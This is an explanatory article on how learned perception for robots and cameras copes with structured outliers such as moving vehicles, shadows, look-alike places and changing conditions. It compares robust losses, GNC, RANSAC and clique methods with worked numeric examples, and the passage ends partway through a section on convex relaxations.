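# Robustness of learned perception to moving objects, other structured outliers and changing conditions

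## What is a structured outlier, and why does it mislead more than random noise?

Learned perception uses trained models, usually neural networks, to interpret sensor data. The models estimate, for example, where a machine is, how far away the nearest wall is, or which way the camera has just turned. Driverless cars, warehouse robots, drones and augmented-reality headsets depend on it. The sensors are mostly cameras and lidar (laser scanners that measure distance). Nearly every method that uses them assumes something about the scene, most often that everything except the sensor stands still. Real streets and rooms contain people, traffic, shadows and mirrors, so some of the data violates the assumption. Research on robustness asks how much of this data a system can handle before its answer goes badly wrong.

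*Structured outliers* are wrong measurements that are connected in space or consistent with one another. The arrangement of bad data matters as much as the amount. Unrelated errors in an image tend to support different answers, so a sensible method can discount them. But if a lorry passes the camera, a hundred image features on its side can all support the same wrong answer about how the camera moved.

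### Perception as an estimation problem

The standard formulation, as Carlone (2022), in *Estimation Contracts for Outlier-Robust Geometric Perception*, sets it out, starts from an unknown quantity x. This could be the pose (position and orientation) of a car in view, or the motion of the camera itself between two frames. The system has n measurements, y₁ to yₙ, and each one obeys

yᵢ = fᵢ(x) + noise

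where fᵢ is a known function that gives the measurement x would produce if there were no noise. In Carlone's example x is the pose of a car, and the measurements are the observed positions of points such as its wheels and headlights.

The system computes x in two stages. The *front end*, typically a neural network in current systems, turns raw pixels or laser returns into measurements, and the *back end* computes x from those measurements. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) points out that the front end also determines which parts of the surroundings become landmarks and how confidently the system relates one pose to another. The back end receives any front-end errors as data.

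The classic back end is least squares. A *residual* is the gap between a measurement and the value that a candidate x predicts, and least squares picks the x with the smallest sum of squared residuals:

minimise over x: Σ ‖yᵢ − fᵢ(x)‖²

Least squares is a good choice when the noise is Gaussian with mean zero, because its answer is then also the maximum-likelihood answer, the x under which the observed measurements are most probable. The answer also gets more precise as data accumulate. If 100 features each carry independent noise with a standard deviation of one pixel, their average has a standard error of a tenth of a pixel.

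But squaring gives large errors far more weight than small ones. A measurement that is 15 pixels off adds 225 to the cost, while one that is a single pixel off adds 1. *Robust Parameter Estimation in Computer Vision* (Stewart, 1999) explains this using the influence function, which tracks how much an estimate changes as one bad point moves further away. For least squares, the change is proportional to the distance and has no limit. In robot mapping, a few gross errors can dominate the quadratic cost and drive the optimiser to a wrong path and a wrong map, according to *Moment-Matching Probabilistic Data Association for Optimization-Based SLAM* (2026).

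### What the errors look like

An *inlier* is a measurement that fits the assumed model up to small noise, and an *outlier* is one that does not. The *inlier threshold* is the largest error at which a measurement still counts as an inlier. The *outlier rate* is the fraction of measurements that are outliers.

An outlier can come from a sensor that is working correctly. A tracker may follow the headlamp of a moving bus to within a tenth of a pixel, but the headlamp is still an outlier because the model treats it as stationary.

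Small noise comes from sources such as limited image resolution and imperfect calibration, and averaging deals with it. Stewart attributes isolated gross errors to other causes, including bright specular highlights, saturated sensors and mistakes by edge and corner detectors. He warns that these errors can be arbitrarily large, so averaging can't reliably remove them. Isolated errors are at least unrelated to one another, but Werner (2025) notes in *Applications of Robust Statistics in Autonomous Driving*, a survey of where contaminated data arise in driving, that outliers can also come in groups.

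Moving objects are the plainest case, and the geometry shows why their features agree so well. Willert and Buczko (2019), in *Some Aspects of Geometric Computer Vision for Analysing Dynamical Scenes*, derive the speed at which a point travels across the image when the camera moves. For a point at depth Z and horizontal image position p, the horizontal speed is

u = (ν₁ − p·ν₃)/Z + a term that depends on rotation but not on depth

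Here ν₁ and ν₃ are the sideways and forward components of the camera's velocity. Strictly, the equation uses the camera's velocity relative to whatever the point belongs to, so points on a rigid moving bus satisfy the same equation as points on the road, but with a different velocity. The image motion separates into groups, one for each rigid motion in view. The bus's features move in the image exactly as they would if the bus were parked and the camera had moved differently, and a method that uses only the displacements cannot distinguish the two cases.

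A program can also sometimes detect a moving object because treating it as static gives a position that is impossible for a static point in view. Willert and Buczko describe an overtaking car whose features, if treated as static, triangulate to positions behind the camera. Features on a vehicle ahead that is moving no faster than the camera triangulate to positions under the road. The test for points under the road applies only to image points below the horizon and requires knowledge of the road's shape.

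Shadows and reflections also produce structured outliers. Methods that track image motion usually assume that a point keeps its brightness as it moves and that neighbouring pixels move together. Werner notes that shadows, reflections and the edges of moving objects all violate these assumptions. When a car's own shadow falls on the road ahead, the shadow's edge travels with the car, so the features along it hardly move in the image and together support the conclusion that the car is standing still. A flat shop window reflects the street as if a second rigid street lay behind the glass. Features on the reflection may give the right camera motion but still add a nonexistent street to the map.

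Switching sensors changes which structured outliers appear but does not eliminate them. Lidar is largely immune to changes in light, according to Werner's survey, but moving objects, occlusions and places that resemble one another still contaminate its data. Satellite navigation receivers pick up signals that have bounced off the ground or surrounding objects. Moving objects also hide the static scene behind them, so a lorry that pulls alongside both adds outliers and removes inliers.

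### A bus crosses the picture

An invented example shows how much the arrangement matters. A camera moves, and its motion shifts every background feature in the image by 10 pixels, give or take noise with a standard deviation of 1 pixel. A bus is driving through the scene, and the features on it shift by 25 pixels with the same noise. The system has 100 features and wants one number, the shift that the camera's own motion caused. (In a real image the shift varies with depth and position, as the equation above implies, and the system searches over camera motions instead of a single number. The logic carries over.)

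Suppose 70 features lie on the background and 30 on the bus. The least-squares estimate of a single number is the mean, here 14.5 pixels. It is 4.5 pixels from the background value and 10.5 from the bus value, so it matches neither. The median, about 10.6, is much closer to the background value. A third rule finds the largest group of features that agree. It slides a window of plus or minus 2 pixels along the scale and returns the centre of the window that holds the most features, which is 10.

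With 10,000 features in the same proportions, the mean would still be 14.5, because 30 per cent of the features would be off by 15 pixels in the same direction. Averaging more features reduces the error from independent noise but not this shared error, so the uncertainty would shrink around the wrong value.

Suppose the outliers are now the majority but scattered, with 40 features on the background and 60 from unrelated mismatches spread evenly from 0 to 200 pixels. The window around 10 still holds about 38 background features, since about 95 per cent of Gaussian noise falls within two standard deviations. A window anywhere else holds about one outlier on average, so the background is clearly the largest group even though 60 per cent of the data is wrong. If those 60 features are on the bus instead, about 57 of them fall within 2 pixels of 25, and the bus becomes the largest group.

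| Features | Mean | Median | Largest agreeing group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 background, 30 on the bus | 14.5 | about 10.6 | 10 |
| 40 background, 60 scattered from 0 to 200 | about 64 | about 33 | 10 |
| 40 background, 60 on the bus | 19 | about 24 | 25 |

The mean and the median in the middle row depend on where the scattered features fall. If the scattered features had spread evenly on both sides of 10, their errors would have largely cancelled, and both figures would have been near 10. The largest group stays at 10 even when the spread is uneven, as long as the scattered features don't cluster somewhere else. With 10 background features and 90 scattered ones, the window at 10 would still hold about 11 features, and chance clusters elsewhere would rarely be that large.

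The high confidence implied by the last row of the table is perhaps more worrying than the wrong answer itself. A natural way to judge a fit is to count the measurements that agree with it. With scattered outliers, about 39 features agreed with the correct answer, including a stray one. About 57 agree with the wrong answer on the bus, so a system that used this count to measure confidence would assign more confidence to the wrong answer.

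### The one-half limit

Statisticians measure worst-case robustness by the *breakdown point*, the smallest fraction of corrupted data that can push an estimate arbitrarily far from the truth. For least squares it is 0, as Stewart explains, because one bad point is enough. In the bus example, one feature that is wrong by 1,000 pixels shifts the mean of 100 features by 10 pixels, and a larger error would shift it further, without limit. The median is much more robust. If 49 of the 100 features are arbitrarily wrong, the median still stays within the range of the 51 good ones.

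Its breakdown point is one half, the highest possible for an estimator that returns a single answer and meets a mild condition. Stewart requires the answer to follow the data under affine changes, so if every measurement shifts by 5, for example, the answer must shift by 5 too. Without this condition, a useless estimator that ignores its data and always returns 10 would exceed the limit, because corrupted data can't change its answer.

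The limit comes from symmetry. If 50 features have the value 10 and another 50 have the value 10 + D, the truth could be 10, with the upper half corrupt, or 10 + D, with the lower half corrupt. The estimator gets the same hundred numbers in both cases, so it must return the same answer, which is at least D/2 from one of the two possible truths. D can be arbitrarily large. The problem is worse when more than half the features are outliers, because they can be arranged so that a fit through them scores best.

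The breakdown point describes the worst possible arrangement of outliers. The 60 scattered outliers were far from the worst, so they left the largest group unharmed. Stewart argues that vision systems often have to cope with data in which more than half of the points are outliers. He says no method can do this in general, but it is possible in particular cases. His example is a plot of points from two surfaces plus some strays. Neither surface accounts for half of the points, yet a person can see both lines at a glance.

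An estimate can also be poor when the share of outliers is below the limit. Stewart describes a line fit that minimises the median squared residual, a method with a breakdown point of one half. When slightly more than half of the points come from the lower of two surfaces, the fitted line has not technically broken down, but it is clearly wrong. The bus has a similar effect on the median. With 51 features on the background and 49 on the bus, the median is about 12.1, which is two pixels off. Noise alone would have moved it by little more than a tenth of a pixel.

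### Outliers to one thing, inliers to another

In a 1997 paper, Stewart coined the term *pseudo-outliers* for measurements like those on the bus, which are outliers to one structure in the data and inliers to another. His 1999 survey describes such data as coming from several populations. In one of its examples, a moving camera films an independently moving object, so the images contain two apparent motions.

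Whether a measurement is an outlier depends on what a program is estimating, so it can't be determined from a single measurement alone. Features on a moving bus are outliers when the program estimates the camera's motion and inliers when it estimates the bus's motion, and a driverless car needs both estimates. When the bus parks, its features become good evidence about the camera's motion.

This leads to a circular problem. A system identifies background features by checking which ones fit the camera's motion, but to estimate that motion it needs to know which features belong to the background. Stewart describes the problem in terms of a line, where nobody can know which points belong to the line before knowing the line itself. Willert and Buczko also describe the circularity, and add that it disappears in a purely static scene, where there is only one relative motion and so nothing to separate.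 Robust estimators address the problem with various schemes for rejecting outliers.

Carlone separates random outliers from *adversarial* ones, a statistical term for the worst case that does not require an attacker. He reports that commonly used estimators still return good answers when most measurements are random outliers. When most are adversarial, the same estimators can land arbitrarily far from the truth, because the outliers can all be consistent with the same arbitrary x and form the largest consistent set. Carlone says in a footnote that robots and cameras often encounter this case in practice. His example, much like the bus, is a large moving object in front of the camera, with most of the features on it instead of on the static scene.

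He gives no frequencies, so "often" is an expert's judgement, not a measurement. The mechanism is plausible, though, because a nearby vehicle can fill much of the image, and its edges and lettering offer more to track than an empty road. One solution is a method that returns a short list of candidate motions, which can include one for the street and one for the bus. A separate step then has to choose from the list. Carlone proves "estimation contracts", conditions on the measurements under which a good estimate is guaranteed, for lists as well as for single answers.

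### Places that look alike

Structured outliers can occur even when nothing moves. *Simultaneous localization and mapping* (SLAM) is the task of estimating a sensor's path and a map of its surroundings together. Odometry estimates the path by adding up the motion from one frame to the next, but small errors accumulate, so after a few hundred metres the estimated path has drifted from the real one. SLAM systems correct this drift with *loop closures*. When the system recognises a place it has visited before, it adds a measurement that links the present pose to the old one, and the back end adjusts the whole path to fit. A single loop closure can therefore remove a great deal of drift, but a false one can distort the whole map.

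Researchers usually score the result with the *absolute trajectory error* (ATE), the root-mean-square distance between the estimated and true camera positions after the two paths are aligned:

ATE = √( (1/n) Σ ‖p̂ᵢ − pᵢ‖² )

where p̂ᵢ is the estimated position at moment i, after alignment, and pᵢ the true one. Alignment is necessary because the estimate has its own arbitrary starting point and direction. With a single camera it has to include the scale too, since image motion alone leaves the size of the scene undetermined. ATE is itself a squared measure. If 99 positions out of 100 are perfect and one is 10 metres off, the ATE is about 1 metre (leaving aside the small correction that alignment would make), which is the same score as for a path that is 1 metre off at every point. A low ATE is good news, but a high one does not distinguish a brief failure from a constant inaccuracy.

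False loop closures arise from *perceptual aliasing*, where different places produce very similar images or scans. Lajoie, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling Perceptual Aliasing in SLAM via Discrete-Continuous Graphical Models*, call it one of the main causes of SLAM failure and argue that the errors it causes are highly correlated because a robot collects its data in sequence.

For example, a robot drives through an office building with two identical corridors 20 metres apart. It drives down the first during frames 20 to 60 and down the second from frame 300 on. Frame 300 matches frame 20, frame 301 matches frame 21, and so on. All these matches are false, and each shifts the robot's estimated position by the same 20 metres in the same direction. A system might check two loop closures against each other by following the circuit from frame 20 to 300, then to 301, 21 and back to 20. The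 circuit closes perfectly because the robot took the same step along both corridors, so the two false matches pass the check. A longer corridor produces more false matches that are consistent with one another.

Lajoie and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated path over a grid of 20 by 10 positions. They added loop closures in groups, each entirely true or entirely false, with up to half of all closures false. They ran two versions of their estimator. One evaluated each closure separately, and the other included a term that favoured accepting or rejecting neighbouring closures together. The version with this term rejected every false closure in every test, and the version without it rejected most of them. Neither rejected a true closure. The errors of Vertigo, an older robust method, grew quickly once more than 30 per cent of the closures were false.

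They also added 20 false loop closures, again in groups, to each of three standard datasets recorded by real robots. One of these, CSAIL, has 1,045 poses and 1,172 links. Most links join consecutive poses, so at most about 130 can be genuine loop closures. The team's method had an average translation error of 0.043, measured against the path that the optimiser finds without outliers, so this is a different quantity from ATE. Vertigo, at its default settings, scored 1.46, almost the same as the 1.45 for odometry with no loop closures at all, so the false links cancelled the benefit of the true ones. On another dataset, FRH, where odometry was already accurate, all of the methods did well.

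These results support the claim about mutual consistency somewhat indirectly. Lajoie and colleagues added the groups of false loop closures themselves, in both the simulation and the real datasets, and did not measure how often look-alike places produce such groups in the wild. Since all of the false closures came in groups, the tests also cannot separate the effect of grouping from the effect of the number of errors. The closest thing to a controlled comparison is between the two versions of their estimator, where modelling the groups gave a real but small gain. Vertigo's poor score may also have another cause. Lajoie and colleagues suggest that such methods may lose accuracy by discarding good loop closures along with the bad, which would also push the error back towards that of odometry. The argument from sequence seems sound to me on its logic alone, but the size of the effect in real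 buildings remains unknown.

### When the conditions themselves change

So far the assumed model has been wrong about only part of the scene, but it can also become wrong as a whole through *distribution shift*, a difference between the data used to train or calibrate a model and the data it receives in use. A network that learned to match features on dry summer days may later have to match them in snow, at night, in another city or through a different lens. Werner's account of contaminated data also covers this case. Data are contaminated whenever the true model differs from the assumed one, and valid observations from the real distribution may then appear as outliers.

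Shift and structured outliers can compound each other, as the bus example shows. If 60 features lie on the background and 40 on the bus, the largest-group rule returns 10. Fog then blurs the distant background, raising its noise from 1 pixel to 3, but the bus is close and its features stay sharp. The inlier threshold is still the 2 pixels that suited clear weather. The window around 10 now holds only about 30 of the background features, while the window around 25 holds 38 of the 40 on the bus. The rule therefore returns 25, although the number of outliers has not changed.

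## How do robust estimators reject outliers?

A robust estimator has to limit the effect of outliers without knowing which measurements they are. It can give less weight to measurements that fit badly, discard a fixed share of them, search for the answer that fits the most measurements, or compare measurements with one another before estimating anything. The examples in this section reuse the street camera with its 100 features, where the background shifts by 10 pixels and the bus by 25, but leave out the one-pixel noise to simplify the arithmetic.

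### Robust losses and their weights

A *robust loss* ρ replaces the square in least squares with a function that grows more slowly for large residuals. The estimator then minimises Σ ρ(rᵢ), where rᵢ is the residual of measurement i. Three common choices, each with a scale c that the user sets, are:

- Huber: ½r² up to c, and c|r| − ½c² beyond it
- Geman-McClure: c²r²/(c² + r²), which flattens out towards c²
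- truncated least squares (TLS): r² up to c, and the constant c² beyond it

The usual solver is *iteratively reweighted least squares* (IRLS). Ramezani, Mattamala and Fallon (2021), in *AEROS*, a method for handling false loop closures, explain it through the slope of the loss. The slope ρ′(r) is the influence of a measurement, and dividing it by the residual gives a weight, w = ρ′(r)/r. IRLS alternates between two steps:

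1. Compute each residual from the current estimate, and each weight from its residual.
2. Hold the weights fixed, find the x that minimises Σ wᵢrᵢ², and go back to step 1 until the estimate settles.

The table gives the weights for c = 3 pixels, scaled so that a perfect fit has weight 1.

| Loss | Weight | Residual 1 | Residual 5 | Residual 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | always 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
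| Huber | 1 up to c, then c/r | 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Geman-McClure | (c²/(c² + r²))² | 0.81 | 0.07 | 0.0015 |
| TLS | 1 up to c, then 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Barron (2017), in *A General and Adaptive Robust Loss Function*, put many such losses into one formula with an adjustable shape α:

ρ(r) = (|α − 2|/α) · [((r/c)²/|α − 2| + 1)^(α/2) − 1]

In the limit α = 2, this loss is squared error. At α = 1 it is a smooth relative of the Huber loss, and at α = −2 it has the Geman-McClure shape. For large residuals, influence levels off at α = 1. When α is below 1, influence declines as the residual grows, so a worse outlier has less effect. As α goes to minus infinity, an outlier more than 3c away has almost no influence. Barron also describes the family as a range of averages, in which minimising the loss gives the mean at α = 2, something like the median at α = 1, and a local peak of the data at minus infinity.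 The bus also forms a peak, so the minimisation can settle there.

### Why the starting point matters

Suppose 70 features lie on the background and 30 on the bus, and IRLS with the Geman-McClure loss starts from the mean, 14.5. The background features have residuals of 4.5 and weights of about 0.095, while the bus features have residuals of 10.5 and weights of about 0.006. The weighted mean is therefore 10.4. The next iteration brings it to about 10.01, and the bus has almost no further effect.

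If the same procedure starts at 25, the bus features have weight 1 and the background features 0.0015. The next estimate is 24.95, and it stays there, even though the background has more than twice as many features. With these numbers, any start above about 19 converges to this estimate. A tracker that begins from its previous estimate could easily start in that range if the bus dominated the previous frame.

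*Globally-convergent Iteratively Reweighted Least Squares for Robust Regression Problems* (Mukhoty, Gopakumar and colleagues, 2020) describes this trap for a version of IRLS that weights each point by 1/|r|, where r is its residual. In the paper's example, all the corrupted points fit one "fake model". If IRLS starts near that model, the corrupted points have tiny residuals and large weights, and the estimate moves towards them. The remedy is to cap the weights at a low value in the early rounds, so that no small group can dominate, and then raise the cap in stages. This works because the good points are the majority.

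If a solver returns the bus value when only a minority of features lie on the bus, the solver has failed, because the loss is lower at the background value. With TLS and c = 3, each rejected feature adds 9 to the loss. When 30 of 100 features lie on the bus, the loss is 270 at the background value and 630 at the bus value. When 60 lie on the bus, the loss is 540 at the background value and 360 at the bus value, so a perfect solver would return the bus value.

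The Huber loss avoids the trap because it is *convex*, so the total loss here has a single minimum, which IRLS reaches from any start. But features still influence the estimate however far they are from it. With 30 features on the bus, the Huber estimate is about 11.3, and with 60 it is 23. *CLIPPER* (Lusk and How, 2024) puts the theoretical breakdown point of the Huber loss at one half but reports that it often fails at lower outlier rates.

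### Graduated non-convexity

*Graduated non-convexity* (GNC) begins with a convex version of the problem, where the start doesn't matter, and sharpens it by degrees into the robust one. Yang, Antonante and colleagues (2019), in *Graduated Non-Convexity for Robust Spatial Perception*, apply it to several problems in robot perception. For the Geman-McClure loss they replace c² with μc², which makes the weight

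w = (μc²/(r² + μc²))²

When μ is large, every weight is close to 1 and the problem is close to least squares. The procedure fits x once with all the weights at 1 and sets μ to 2r²/c², where r is the largest residual. It then updates the weights, refits x, divides μ by 1.4 and repeats until μ falls below 1. The TLS version instead starts with μ near zero and increases it.

With 30 features on the bus, the first fit is 14.5 and μ starts at 24.5. The background features get weight 0.84 and the bus features 0.44, a much smaller contrast than with plain IRLS. The estimate then falls to 12.8, 11.7, 10.9 and 10.5, and continues towards 10. With 60 features on the bus, the first fit is 19, and the same steps lead to 25.

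GNC can also miss the largest group. Suppose 40 background features shift by 10 pixels, 30 features on the bus shift by 25, and 30 on a second bus shift by 40. The mean shift is 23.5, close to that of the first bus. As μ falls, the estimate dips to about 22 and then settles at 25, where only 30 features agree. The robust loss is lower at 10, but by the time the smoothed loss that GNC minimizes is also lower there, the estimate is already in the valley around 25. Yang and colleagues say that they cannot guarantee the best solution.

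Yang and colleagues found that their GNC solvers tolerated 70 to 80 per cent outliers in most tests, and that the TLS version tolerated 90 per cent on the robot dataset CSAIL. Lajoie and colleagues had added grouped false loop closures to the same dataset, but Yang and colleagues made theirs by linking random pairs of poses with random measurements, so the errors did not agree with one another. The results show that GNC copes with scattered outliers. They don't show whether it copes with consistent ones, such as those from the bus.

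More recent work uses GNC as a wrapper around other solvers. *SPARSER* (2026) combines GNC with IRLS and the Geman-McClure loss on multi-robot mapping data whose outliers arose naturally during collection. Its runs still start from odometry to give every solver a reasonable initial guess. GNC also works with Barron's family of losses, because lowering α step by step makes the loss less convex. *An Adaptive Graduated Nonconvexity Loss Function for Robust Nonlinear Least Squares Solutions* (2023) gives the weights for the whole family in closed form.

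### Least trimmed squares

*Least trimmed squares* (LTS) keeps a fixed number h of the n measurements and ignores the rest:

minimise over x and w: Σ wᵢrᵢ², with each wᵢ equal to 0 or 1 and Σ wᵢ = h

Least trimmed squares chooses the estimate x that minimizes the sum of the h smallest squared residuals. An iterative method, such as one in *New algorithms for computing the least trimmed squares estimator* (2022), starts with a fixed h and an initial estimate. It keeps the h measurements that best fit the estimate, refits x to them, and repeats.

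Choosing h is difficult. With 30 features on the bus and h = 70, the iteration finds the background even when it starts at 25. It first keeps all 30 bus features and 40 background ones, which gives an estimate of 16.4, and the 70 features closest to that estimate are exactly the background ones. If the user expects only 10 outliers and sets h = 90, the fit has to include 20 bus features and gives 13.3. With h = 50, the true optimum still fits only the background, although it discards 20 good features, but the iteration gets stuck at 19 if it starts at 25, which matches neither group.

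As Carlone notes, robots and vision systems usually do not know how many outliers to expect. Even knowing the correct number would not help when outliers are the majority. If 60 features are on the bus and 40 are on the background, h = 40 is the correct setting, but LTS can still pick the 40 bus features that agree best. With noise, these fit one another more tightly than the 40 background features do.

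### Consensus maximisation and RANSAC

*Consensus maximisation* fixes an inlier threshold c instead of an outlier rate, and looks for the x that leaves the most measurements with residuals within c. This is the largest-group rule from the bus example. Tzoumas (2020), in the lecture slides *Outlier-Robust Spatial Perception*, derives it from TLS. Residuals below c are assumed to belong to inliers and are not penalised, so the loss is 0 up to c and c² beyond, and minimising it maximises the number of inliers. Antonante, Tzoumas and colleagues (2020), in *Outlier-Robust Estimation*, show that TLS can reject more measurements than consensus maximisation and still give a more accurate estimate.

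Antonante and colleagues also prove, under a standard conjecture about computation, that no reasonably fast algorithm can even approximate the correct set of outliers in every case. Programs therefore use heuristics, most often *random sample consensus* (RANSAC), which Fischler and Bolles introduced in 1981. It works as follows:

1. Draw s measurements at random, where s is the smallest number that determines x.
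2. Compute x from them.
3. Count how many of all the measurements lie within c of that x.
4. Repeat N times, keep the x with the highest count, and usually refit it to all of its inliers.

To find N, let w be the fraction of inliers. A sample of s measurements contains only inliers with probability about wˢ, so N samples all contain at least one outlier with probability (1 − wˢ)ᴺ. For a probability p of drawing at least one clean sample, this must be no more than 1 − p. Taking logarithms gives

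N = log(1 − p)/log(1 − wˢ)

rounded up. The motion of a calibrated camera between two images takes five point matches. With p = 0.99, N is then 26 at 70 per cent inliers and 448 at 40 per cent. The sample size matters just as much. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, gives 49 trials for a line (two points) at 30 per cent inliers and over 70,000 for a model that takes eight.

The term wˢ slightly overestimates the chance of drawing only inliers, because each inlier drawn leaves fewer for the next draw. Schönberger, Larsson and Pollefeys (2025), in *Fixing the RANSAC Stopping Criterion*, trace this approximation to the 1981 paper and say that nearly all implementations still use it. With 40 inliers among 100 features, the exact formula gives 525 trials instead of 448. In their synthetic test of ellipse fitting with 20 per cent inliers, it improved the score by about 6 per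 cent at the loosest error limit but required 49 per cent more trials. Noise is another reason to run more trials, because a sample containing only inliers can still give a poor x if the points are noisy. *Accurate Motion Estimation through Random Sample Aggregated Consensus* (2017) advises two or three times the theoretical number.

The formula also suggests that Yang and colleagues may have given RANSAC too few trials when they compared it with GNC. In their three tests with random mismatches, RANSAC failed at 90 per cent outliers with samples of 3, at 50 per cent with samples of 12, and at 60 per cent with samples of 4. For 99 per cent confidence it would have needed 4,603, 18,861 and 178 trials respectively, but they capped it at 1,000, 10,000 and 100. Those caps may explain some of GNC's advantage, though raising them would also have made RANSAC slower.

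### Why more trials do not help against the bus

The trial count covers only the chance of drawing one clean sample, but RANSAC selects that sample's motion only if it fits more features than any other. Suppose 60 of the 100 features lie on the bus. In 448 trials, RANSAC should draw about 5 samples wholly from the background and about 35 wholly from the bus. Each bus sample yields a valid rigid motion that fits 60 features, while the best background sample yields one that fits 40. More trials therefore make RANSAC more likely to select the motion of the bus.

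The inlier share w is usually unknown, so most programs recompute N from the inlier share of the best x so far. *MAGSAC* (2018) gives this standard stopping rule. Once RANSAC finds the bus, w becomes 0.6 and N drops to 57. The search is then more likely than not to end without drawing a single clean background sample. A bus with a smaller inlier share than the background doesn't cause this problem, because it gives a larger N than the background requires.

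Developers who use RANSAC to reject moving objects sometimes state the assumption this requires, which is that the background has more feature points than the moving objects. *Free Space Estimation using Occupancy Grids and Dynamic Object Detection* (2017) makes this assumption and treats RANSAC's outliers as the moving objects. *SMF-VO* (2025) also uses RANSAC to deal with independently moving objects, and estimates camera motion from three-point samples. At 40 per cent inliers, its stricter p of 99.99 per cent would take only 140 trials. Small samples therefore save much time, but they don't change the count of supporters.

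A better way of scoring each candidate does not remove the problem either. According to *RANSAC Scoring Done Right* (2026), the popular scores perform almost identically when the threshold is well tuned, and only plain inlier counting is measurably worse. *SupeRANSAC* (2025) describes scores that set the threshold automatically by minimising the probability that the agreement arose by chance. Sixty features on one rigid vehicle do not agree by chance, so such a score should rate the bus very highly.

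*Track, Check, Repeat*, a 2021 paper on learning to track objects without labels, reports that RANSAC's estimate of camera motion is "often catastrophically wrong" because of bad matches or moving objects. Its method therefore runs RANSAC forwards and backwards in time and measures how far the two estimates disagree. This should expose unstable estimates, but the two runs will agree if both fit the motion of the same moving object, such as a bus.

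*Multimotion Visual Odometry (MVO)* (2018) describes another option, sequential RANSAC, which finds the dominant motion, removes its features and searches the rest for the next motion. With 60 features on the bus and 40 on the background, the second pass would easily recover the background. But real scenes also contain scattered mismatches, which make up a growing share of the data as each motion is removed. A separate step then has to identify which motion is the camera's, as with Carlone's lists of candidate motions.

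### Pairwise consistency and cliques

Measurements can also be checked against one another before any estimate exists. Lusk and How do this for two sets of 3D points, such as successive lidar scans. Each *association* pairs a point p in one scan with a point q in the other. A rigid motion preserves distances, so for two correct associations i and j the quantity

δ = ‖pᵢ − pⱼ‖ − ‖qᵢ − qⱼ‖

should be close to zero. The program draws a graph with one node per association and an edge between any two for which |δ| is below a tolerance ε. It then looks for a large *clique*, a set of nodes in which every pair has an edge. Random mismatches rarely agree with one another, and *CLIPPER+* (2024) shows the graph getting sparser as their share rises. CLIPPER also weights each edge by how small δ is and searches for the densest clique. In point-cloud tests it remained robust up to at least 95 per cent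 outliers, while competing methods began to fail at 80 per cent.

A rigid bus passes this test. The distance from its headlamp to its rear wheel is the same in both scans, so an edge joins every pair of correctly tracked bus features. If 60 features lie on the bus and 40 on the background, the bus features form a clique of 60 and the background features a clique of 40, so the largest clique is the bus. Few edges connect the two cliques if the bus has moved far enough to change its distances to the background. If a vehicle moves forward by less than ε, its features are still consistent with the background, so they join the background clique and add a small error.

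Lusk and How state that the correct associations form the largest clique if noise and outliers are "random and unstructured". *ROBIN* (2020), which applies the clique search to a wider range of measurements, likewise assumes there are more compatible inliers than outliers. Finding the largest clique can be slow, so *ROBIN* also offers a faster approximation, the *k-core*, a set of nodes that each have at least k neighbours within the set.

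In SLAM the associations are loop closures. Pairwise consistency maximisation (PCM) keeps the largest set of loop closures that are consistent in pairs. The two identical corridors from the last section make it fail in the same way as the bus does if their false matches outnumber the true ones. *TACO* (Olivastri, Pretto and Fischer, 2026) builds a consistent set one closure at a time as the robot drives, and periodically rechecks it for closures accepted by mistake. *Who Went Where When on the Lunar Surface* (2026) considers teams of rovers in which some send false data. It rates PCM and GNC as very effective against look-alike places, but insufficient against rovers that actively mislead the others.

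### What the user has to supply

| Method | Inputs | Answer with 60 of 100 features on the bus |
|---|---|---|
| Huber loss | scale c | 23 |
| Geman-McClure or TLS with IRLS | scale c, starting point | 10 or 25, depending on the start |
| GNC | scale c | 25 |
| Least trimmed squares | number to keep; a starting point if solved iteratively | 25 at the optimum |
| RANSAC | threshold c, confidence p | 25 |
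| Largest clique | tolerance ε between pairs | the bus |

Nearly every method needs a threshold or scale. Antonante and colleagues point out that finding one takes controlled data collection or trial and error, and that it can become outdated, for instance when a flat tyre makes a robot's odometry noisier. They offer versions of their algorithms that adjust it automatically. Even a correct threshold only separates good fits from bad ones, so it can't be used to tell which of two good fits corresponds to the street.

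A starting point can supply that information. With 60 features on the bus, IRLS with the Geman-McClure loss stays on the background from any start below about 17 pixels. Wheel odometry or a gyroscope could provide such a start, because neither depends on the camera images. Researchers usually present the need for a starting point as a weakness, and it was one when the bus had a minority of the features. But GNC, RANSAC and clique methods, which don't need a starting point, cannot use the evidence from these sensors in their basic forms.

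## When can a robust estimate be guaranteed?

With 60 of the 100 features on the bus, a perfect solver returns 25 pixels, an error of 15 pixels. To guarantee an estimate near the truth, a program must find the best-scoring answer, and the data must ensure that this answer is near the truth. Researchers have made much more progress on finding the best-scoring answer than on showing when it is near the truth.

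### Finding the best score

In the bus example the search is easy because x is a single number, but the work grows quickly as x gains components. Chin, Cai and Neumann (2018), in *Robust Fitting in Computer Vision*, proved that consensus maximisation is NP-hard, so under the usual assumption that P ≠ NP, no algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the number of measurements N and the dimension d of x. They also found that the exponent on N has to grow with d. If the exponent were d itself, 100 measurements would take 100 steps for one unknown and 10¹² for the six numbers of a pose. No polynomial-time scheme can get arbitrarily close to the maximum on every input either.

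Antonante and colleagues extend their hardness result to TLS by constructing inputs on which no fast algorithm can determine whether rejecting a few measurements leaves a nearly perfect fit, or whether every comparable fit has to reject many times more.

Exact solvers do exist. One method, *branch and bound*, divides the space of answers into boxes, computes a lower bound on the loss in each, and discards every box that can't beat the best answer so far. Its running time is exponential in the worst case. Huang, Peng and colleagues (2026) apply it to truncated losses in *Global Truncated Loss Minimization for Robust and Threshold-Resilient Geometric Estimation*. They argue that consensus maximisation depends heavily on the inlier threshold because it only counts inliers. In their regression tests, minimising the truncated loss worked much better than consensus maximisation when the threshold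 was badly set.

### Relaxations and certificates

Convex relaxation avoids the exhaustive search. TLS can be written with a switch ωᵢ for each measurement, equal to 1 if the estimator keeps it and 0 if not:

minimise over x and ω: Σ [ωᵢ‖yᵢ − fᵢ(x)‖² + (1 − ωᵢ)c²]

The condition ωᵢ² = ωᵢ forces each switch to be 0 or 1, and rotations obey polynomial equations too, so for many perception problems the whole task involves only polynomials. Carlone describes how a *moment relaxation* of order r then works:

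1. List all products of the unknowns up to degree r. For two unknowns and r = 2 the list is 1, x₁, x₂, x₁², x₁x₂, x₂².
2. Multiply the list by itself to get a matrix X of pairwise products. Every polynomial up to degree 2r is a linear function of the entries of X.
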